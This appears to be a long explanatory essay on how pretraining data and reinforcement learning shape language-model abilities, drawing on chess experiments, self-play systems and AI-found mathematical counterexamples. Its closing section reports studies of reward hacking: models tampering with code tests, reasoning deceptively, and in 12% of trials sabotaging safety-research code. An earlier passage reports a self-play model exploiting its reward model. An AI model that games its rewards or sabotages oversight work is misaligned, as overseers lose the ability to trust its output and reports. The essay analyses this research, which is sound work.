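Learning the individual skills first also matters. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two ways of training a small Llama model to answer questions that combine skills. The model reached 36.93% accuracy on the hardest, "zero-shot" test when it was taught the separate skills and then trained on combined questions with reinforcement learning, compared with 10.46% after supervised training on combined questions. Supervised training did better on more familiar combinations, as one would expect if it relied more on remembered patterns.

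### How much the pretraining data must contain

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled every stage of training to find out how much a model needs to have seen beforehand. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. A program made each problem by turning a graph of interdependent quantities into a story about, for instance, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

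In the first experiment, the pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever lengths the model had practised.
- Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, improved pass@128 both at those lengths and at 15 to 20 operations. The largest reported gain was 42%.
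- Much easier or much harder practice problems did not reliably produce such gains.

Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue argue that this reconciles the two sides of the pass@k debate. Yang Yue's group tested models on mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, so reinforcement learning had little room to increase the share of problems the models could solve. It has more room on less familiar problems, but the model has to succeed often enough to receive some reward.

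The second experiment varied the pretraining data instead. For every model, this data included problems of up to 20 operations set in one kind of story. Problems set in a second kind of story had only two operations, and their share of the data varied between models. When that share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skills to the second kind of story. When it was 1%, the model could solve even 20-operation problems of that kind after reinforcement learning.

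This result partly supports and partly weakens the objection that the model's skills came from its training data. The model needed the simple examples, but they included none of the long solutions it later produced in that setting. It had seen long solutions in the first kind of story and may have carried their structure over. The researchers compared the solutions' structures and found that the model mostly reused familiar ones for short problems and produced more unfamiliar ones for long problems.

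The 1% threshold may not apply to larger models, because it is unclear whether the proportion or the absolute amount of data matters. If the percentage refers to tokens, 1% of this dataset is 100 million tokens, whereas 1% of DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data would be 148 billion.

The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with further training on demonstrations. This further training, called *mid-training*, continues pretraining on data closer to the problems used for reinforcement learning, in this case worked problems with 11 to 14 operations. With the same total amount of computation, mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of those lengths. A larger share of reinforcement learning worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than the demonstrations.

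In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also removed natural language. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements generated from a grammar, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off, similar to the result in Yuan's experiment. Because the researchers knew the pretraining distribution and could check every replacement, no hidden human example can explain the improvement.

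### Is a new combination a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. Their model learned a new skill under this definition, though a critic could reply that it only rearranged abilities it already had.

If that reply were applied consistently, AlphaZero would not have discovered anything either. The rules already allowed every move it played, and its plans surprised grandmasters because of how it combined those moves. By the same standard, a proof that used known rules of inference would not be new, nor would a program written in an existing programming language.

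The two sets of parts still differ in an important way. The rules of chess specify only which moves are legal, while a language model's parts include methods that people have already found useful, such as checking a result or breaking a problem into subgoals. People may therefore have done much of the work of finding a good strategy before reinforcement learning starts.

The probability of the combination before training roughly measures how much work remains. If a chess position offers about 30 legal moves, a random player has about one chance in 600 trillion of choosing a particular sequence of ten moves. A language model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time has about one chance in 165 of getting all ten right. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because many sequences of chess moves may be good. Even so, AlphaZero had much more to find through training and search than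 this language model would.

Arranging operations in an unfamiliar structure is more novel than repeating a familiar operation more times. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two by drawing Countdown solutions as trees. For example, (a + b) × (c − d) has one operation in each branch, whereas a − (b × (c + d)) has two in the right branch and none in the left. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers and use tree shapes they had not practised. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and still struggled with right-heavy ones.

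Finding a different kind of solution has proved harder than combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) tested both in mathematics. Reinforcement learning greatly improved individual skills, often raising accuracy above 69%, but the gains usually did not carry over to problems that required combining two skills. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models combined skills better in programming, where they wrote simulations of moving objects. A model that had practised features such as gravity and rotation separately could combine them. It still scored near zero on unusual cases, such as perfectly periodic motion, that required a different approach. The paper suggests that merging parts of a simulation is easier than inventing new reasoning steps. These results come from particular training runs in 2025, so later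 models may do better.

### Chess as a direct comparison

Chess allows a closer comparison with AlphaZero because the task is the same. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. Each prompt described the board and listed the legal moves. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose a move.

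In one version, the model earned a reward only for the puzzle's correct move. In the other, the reward was a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after whichever move the model chose. This second reward gave the model much more information than AlphaZero gets from the result of a game. The network had learned from 15 billion examples labelled by the chess engine Stockfish, and it solved 95.4% of puzzles on its own.

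The more detailed reward usually worked better, but all the models levelled off at 25–30% accuracy on puzzles. A chess program rated 1,800 Elo solves 66.5%. With the simpler reward, two of the three models failed to learn at all.

Hwang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning by OpenAI's o3 and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models' explanations became more thorough, but their accuracy plateaued at a similar level, and Llama's declined.

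The researchers attribute the plateau to a lack of chess knowledge from pretraining. When they asked the original models to write out the position after one to five moves, none of the answers was correct, although a single wrong symbol was enough to make an answer wrong. The models also had trouble choosing the better of two moves. The versions trained to follow instructions scored 52–54%, barely better than guessing.

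Missing knowledge cannot be the full explanation, since AlphaZero also began without knowledge of chess strategy. Its search used an exact simulator to keep track of the board, and self-play supplied a huge number of complete games. Hwang's models had to work out future positions in text and practised on a small set of isolated moves. A better test of the researchers' explanation would add chess text to one model's pretraining and keep everything else the same. The researchers cite a language model that reached 1,788 Elo after fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of chess games, which fits their explanation.

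*The Weight of Silence* (2026) found a similar plateau in another model. Reinforcement learning reduced illegal moves and eliminated false claims of checkmate, even though the quality of the moves stopped improving.

Language models later rose well above this plateau. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports estimated ratings of 2,071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2,201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, both general-purpose models. The paper's own system, QUEEN, reached 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730 on the same online scale.

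QUEEN connects a language model to a specialised chess network that already plays at a near-superhuman level. The language model analyses the positions after several promising moves, combines the results into one explanation and trains on it. Its rating started at 1,782 and rose over seven rounds of this training. Bhaskar and colleagues took the idea from AlphaZero, which also trains its network on the results of search. QUEEN's success is consistent with the view that Hwang's models lacked both chess knowledge and a good way to look ahead, but it does not show which lack mattered more.

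### What "zero" means in Absolute Zero and Language Self-Play

AlphaZero's name has encouraged similar names for language models, although "zero" refers to something different in each case.

| System | What "zero" refers to | What the system starts from |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No human games | Random parameters |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No worked solutions between pretraining and reinforcement learning | A model pretrained on human text |
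| Absolute Zero | No outside problems or answers during reinforcement learning | A model pretrained on human text |
| Language Self-Play Zero | A zero-sum game between two roles | A pretrained model that also follows instructions |

The names can mislead even specialists. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model when it trained R1, but the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning from a randomly initialised base.

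In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and solve programming problems. Each problem has a program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one of them from the other two. Running the code in Python checks that the problem is valid and the answer is correct.

The model earns a reward for writing problems that are difficult but possible for it to solve. The reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the model's average success rate on the problem, except that a problem it never solves earns 0. A problem it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This rule favours problems near the limit of what the model can do, where Zhang, Neubig and Yue found gains in coverage.

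This training raised the average mathematics score of a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 10.9 points, and that of a Qwen model specialised in code by 15.2 points. The code model started 3.6 points behind the general model and finished 0.7 ahead. Both were trained with the same method, so the starting models must account for much of this difference. Larger starting models also gained more.

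*Absolute Zero* reports that behaviours such as trial and error emerged during training, but the model could have learned them from its pretraining text. The paper is better evidence that a pretrained model can write useful practice problems for itself.

Language Self-Play depends even more on human data. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one Llama model act as both a Challenger that writes difficult instructions and a Solver that follows them. A separate reward model scored the answers. In the full version, the original Llama also scored them against criteria the researchers had written, such as whether an answer was clear and useful.

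In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the full version beat the original model 40.6% of the time, and a model trained on an existing set of instructions beat it 40.9% of the time. With ties counted separately, the original model would beat itself about a third of the time. Self-play thus worked almost as well as training on the existing instructions, though it still started from a model trained on human text.

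The method also needed help to stay close to human language. Kuba and colleagues penalized departures from the original model, partly to stop the Challenger from writing meaningless text. In some runs without the quality scores, the Solver learned to exploit a reward model by answering most requests in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful.

### Starting a language model from random parameters

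A closer equivalent of AlphaZero would be a language model trained by reinforcement learning from scratch. No published general language model seems to have been trained this way. The main obstacle is that random text, unlike random play in Go, almost never earns a reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random model's chance of writing a particular five-token answer is about one in 3 × 10²³.

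*ZeroHero* (2026) comes closer than most work on language models. It trained agents with up to 50 million parameters from random initialisation to act and use language in three simulated environments. Before reinforcement learning, however, the agents learned from expert demonstrations. In the game Crafter, these included reasoning and actions by a Qwen model that had learned from human text, so the agents received human data indirectly.

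David Silver, lead author of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers, now runs Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company aims to build superintelligence using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Adshead (2026) describes it in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* as an "anti-LLM" developer of reinforcement learning "superlearners". Both reports describe the company's plans rather than a trained system.

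## Judging discoveries and cheating by current language models

Researchers have retrained small language models on data of their choosing, but outsiders cannot do this with the strongest commercial models. They can compare a model's output with existing human work and read what its developers have published about its training. These checks are relevant to current disputes about whether language models can make discoveries and why they sometimes cheat.

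### Sutton's argument about discovery

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argues that a model trained only to imitate cannot make scientific discoveries. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he starts from an old joke about research, in which the good parts of a paper are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton argues that an imitative model's good output comes from the human material it learned from, and that the model has no way to tell whether anything it produces beyond that material is good.

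According to Sutton, discovery takes three steps:

1. Variation produces different candidates.
2. Evaluation tests them.
3. Selective retention keeps the ones that work, so that later attempts can build on them.

Evolution and reinforcement learning both combine variation with evaluation. A purely imitative model can produce many different outputs, but it doesn't evaluate them. The evaluation can come from people, who pick the best of several images, or from a clear goal, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs correctly.

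Sutton therefore exempts systems that include such a test. His examples include AlphaGo with its move 37, AlphaZero, AlphaProof, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. AlphaFold fits the argument least well, since it learned mainly from structures that scientists had measured. Claude Code is the most important exemption here because it runs on a language model pretrained on human text. By including it, Sutton accepts that a system can start from human text and still make discoveries. His complaint is about missing feedback, so it differs from the training-data objection.

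It is also unclear which current models the argument covers. RLVR has all three steps during training, with the automatic check as the evaluation. According to The Decoder, Sutton's argument is about models that do not evaluate their own output when in use. But a reasoning model often tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. If this counts as evaluation, the argument does not cover most of the models people now use for research. Otherwise, a discovery by a model with no outside test would be a counterexample.

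In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel gave Sutton a different reply, that language models might serve as a foundation for further learning. Sutton doubts this. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, in The Tech, describes an MIT lecture in which he said that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but eventually holds it back. He wants agents that keep learning while in use, but acknowledged that he could not yet show a large-scale example because reliable continual learning does not exist. He has since founded a lab to build AI that learns in real time, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

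### AlphaProof had both human proofs and a checker

AlphaProof shows that a system can learn from an outside test and still use human data. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. They pretrained its network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps from Lean's human-written library. Another model translated roughly a million human problems into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, Lean checked the results, and training reinforced the successful steps.

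The system later solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. It could not have copied those solutions, because the problems were new. But it had been trained on proofs written by people before it earned any reward, and people had also written its practice problems, mostly to be solvable by known methods. Sutton can fairly call its results discoveries, but they are not evidence that reward alone produces mathematical skill.

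### The unit distance conjecture

Mathematics is a good place to test claims of discovery because a proof is either valid or not and mathematicians publish their results. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the largest possible number of pairs also approaches 1.

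An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). For infinitely many values of *n*, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

Mathematician Terence Tao compares the old and new constructions in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on the blog What's new. Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where *a* and *b* are whole and *i* is the square root of −1. Some primes split into two mirror-image factors in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives numbers such as 4 + 7i and 8 − i, both at distance √65 from zero. With *t* such primes there are about 2^t choices, so each grid point has many others at the same distance. Rescaling the grid turns that distance into 1.

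The Gaussian integers have degree 2. In a suitable number system of degree D, each prime can split into D/2 mirror-image pairs, which gives about 2^(Dt/2) choices. If the primes have size around T, the construction needs about n = T^(Dt/2) points, so the number of pairs is roughly

n · 2^(Dt/2) = n^(1 + log 2 / log T)

Erdős kept D fixed and used more and more primes. That forces the primes to get larger, so T grows and the exponent falls towards 1. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let D grow, so the exponent stays above 1. The formula leaves out some losses, and much of the real proof is about finding number systems where those losses stay small.

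### What was already in the literature

Number theorists already knew of such systems. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. Their companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), traces the argument's main ingredients to earlier work. Others had used the same towers of number systems to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in this problem.

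Claims that a language model has solved an open problem need a careful search of the literature. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two young enthusiasts announced on Christmas Day 2025 that a language model had solved another Erdős problem, number 333. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. The unit distance result is much less likely to have been published before, because the problem was one of the best known in its field, specialists had tried it for decades, and most of them believed the opposite of what the model proved.

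Mathematicians' later work also suggests that the idea was new to them. Within weeks, Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ could be 0.014, and by July the best value was about 0.036. Four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. If the method had been common knowledge, someone would probably have tried these applications sooner.

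The answer therefore did not come from the training text, but Alon and colleagues give several reasons to think that the text contained much of the skill the model needed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if it had looked, although nobody had a reason to assemble such a team. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea too daunting. Sawin explains that the natural generalisation of Erdős's method gives the same bound in any fixed number system, so it does not suggest that a sequence of number systems would give a better one.

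Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how far an expert is from the proof by the shortest set of hints, encoded in *k* bits, that would let them reconstruct it in time *t*. Since the expert could instead try every possible hint, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. One hint here would be to look for a counterexample, which carries about 4.3 bits, rather than one, for someone who gave the conjecture only a 5% chance of being false. Gowers stresses that he is speculating, but he guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture.

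On this view, the model combined known parts in an arrangement that experts were unlikely to try. The experiments on composition of skills showed the same pattern at a far lower level of difficulty. This view also implies that text alone cannot account for the model's priorities. Arul Shankar, who read its chain of thought, reports that it spent most of its effort on constructing a counterexample. A model that followed the balance of human opinion would have spent that effort on a proof.

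### The Jacobian conjecture

Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps that turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches volume around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends points that lie close together to different points. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map sends all points to different points, and another polynomial map can undo it.

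The counterexample is short enough to print:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions but remains open in two. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

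Anyone can check the counterexample in minutes, but finding it was hard. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), also on What's new, Tao notes that the determinant of such a map could have degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. He considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find a counterexample.

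Tao also gives an explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. A small change to a pair moves the roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication can therefore send distant pairs to the same cubic, but not nearby ones. Surprisingly, a suitable slice of this space of pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space.

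These facts about polynomials are elementary and widely taught, so Fable 5 could have learned all of them from text. Whether it reasoned this way is unknown. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* noted at the time that neither the prompts nor the model's output was public. The map itself cannot have come from the literature, because mathematicians had sought a counterexample for decades and a published one would have settled the question. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude about the conjecture just after the announcement, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. This reply is consistent with the map being new, but it is weak evidence, because Cook does not give the version of Claude and a model can fail to recall something in its training data.

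### What the developers have published

OpenAI describes its model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics, targeted at this problem, or given a separate system for searching through proof strategies. Its training could still have included a great deal of mathematics. The announcement does not list the pretraining data or the problems used in reinforcement learning, and it does not compare the model with its base model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the result came from pretraining text and how much from reinforcement learning.

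According to Alon and colleagues, the model wrote the mathematical argument in one attempt, and people then used another OpenAI tool to improve the presentation. This seems to conflict with a strict reading of Sutton's argument, because the model apparently sorted good ideas from bad without an outside checker. Developers normally train reasoning models with rewards, so the result does not contradict the claim about pure imitation. People also did some of the selecting, since OpenAI ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems and publicised a success. Wood warns that the result does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

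OpenAI released many more mathematical results in October 2026. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that the company had not disclosed the training, the procedure or the failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that works only where answers can be checked. This criticism does not cast doubt on the theorems, but it is a good reason not to treat them as evidence about how well the same training would work outside mathematics.

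### Silver's bet on experience

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that learning without human data will go further. Silver and Sutton gave the reasoning in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where they argued that human data is running out as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, and that existing data cannot capture new theorems and breakthroughs.

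The 2026 results support half of this. The theorems were missing from the data, but models that started from that data still reached them. Silver and Sutton could answer that reinforcement learning took the models beyond the data, and nobody can show otherwise without details of the training.

Kahn reports that Silver's company, Ineffable, raised $1.1 billion for this attempt in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, in Europe's largest seed round. Three of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which did use human replays. If the company produced a capable mathematician from experience alone, that would show that human text is unnecessary for such skills. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it might be due to the method, the environments or the budget.

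### Does cheating come from text or from reward?

In reward hacking, a model earns reward through an exploit, such as getting a program past its tests without solving the problem. Some researchers also worry about scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. As with discoveries, there are two competing explanations for this misconduct. One is that models were trained on many stories and articles about AI systems that behave this way. The other is that rewarding cheating is enough to produce the behavior.

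Reward alone can produce exploits. The agent that learned to circle in a lagoon in the boat-racing game CoastRunners was trained without any text, so it could not have learned about cheating from reading. But its behavior involved no lie and no idea of a developer to deceive, so we can learn little about scheming from it.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic directly tested how text influences models. They generated two sets of documents, neither of which showed how to hack rewards. One described Claude as a model that often hacks its rewards, and the other as a model that does not. After further pretraining on the first set, models became more sycophantic, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tampered with the tests for their code. Training on the second set left these behaviours unchanged or reduced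 them.

Since the researchers changed only the text, this is strong evidence that training a model on text about misconduct can cause some misconduct. But every kind of later training they tried, including ordinary training for helpfulness and honesty, eliminated the test tampering and deceptive reasoning, though a slight tendency to maximise reward remained.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to pretraining from the start, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while those about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Choosing an action in a short written scenario is much easier than carrying out a plan, so these figures do not predict how often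 a deployed agent would misbehave.

The most informative study of reward's influence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (November 2025), also from Anthropic. They gave a pretrained model information about some ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where those exploits worked. The model learned to use them, and at about the same point in training it began to behave badly in ways that had never earned reward. It expressed harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and, in 12% of trials, tried to sabotage code for safety research.

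The wider misconduct appeared only after the model had been rewarded for cheating, so reading about the exploits was not enough to cause it. The experiment did not test reward alone, however, because the researchers had given the model text describing the exploits, and the model had learned from human writing what sort of character cheats.

One of their comparisons suggests that this second kind of knowledge matters. In some runs, they told the model in the prompt that exploiting the scoring was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. The reward was the same in these runs, but the model no longer had the same reason to regard cheating as wrong. A learner without language could not have made that distinction. Reward seems to explain why the model cheated, and associations from text help to explain why the cheating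 spread to other behaviour.

A cleaner experiment would use four training runs, one for each combination of training data with or without text about AI misconduct and a scoring rule with or without an exploit. The runs without such text would need filtered pretraining data, because an ordinary corpus contains plenty of it. If a model from a filtered run with an exploit began to sabotage research as well as cheat, that would be strong evidence against the explanation that the sabotage comes from such text.

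The remedy depends on the cause. If text is the main cause, developers should filter their pretraining data or add accounts of AI systems that behave well. If reward is the main cause, cleaner data will not help for long, and developers need to repair the scoring rules and remove exploits from the training environments. If the two combine, developers can also change what cheating means to the model, as the permissive prompt did, but the model will still cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the cheating also worked. Standard safety training on chat conversations was less reliable, because the model then behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.
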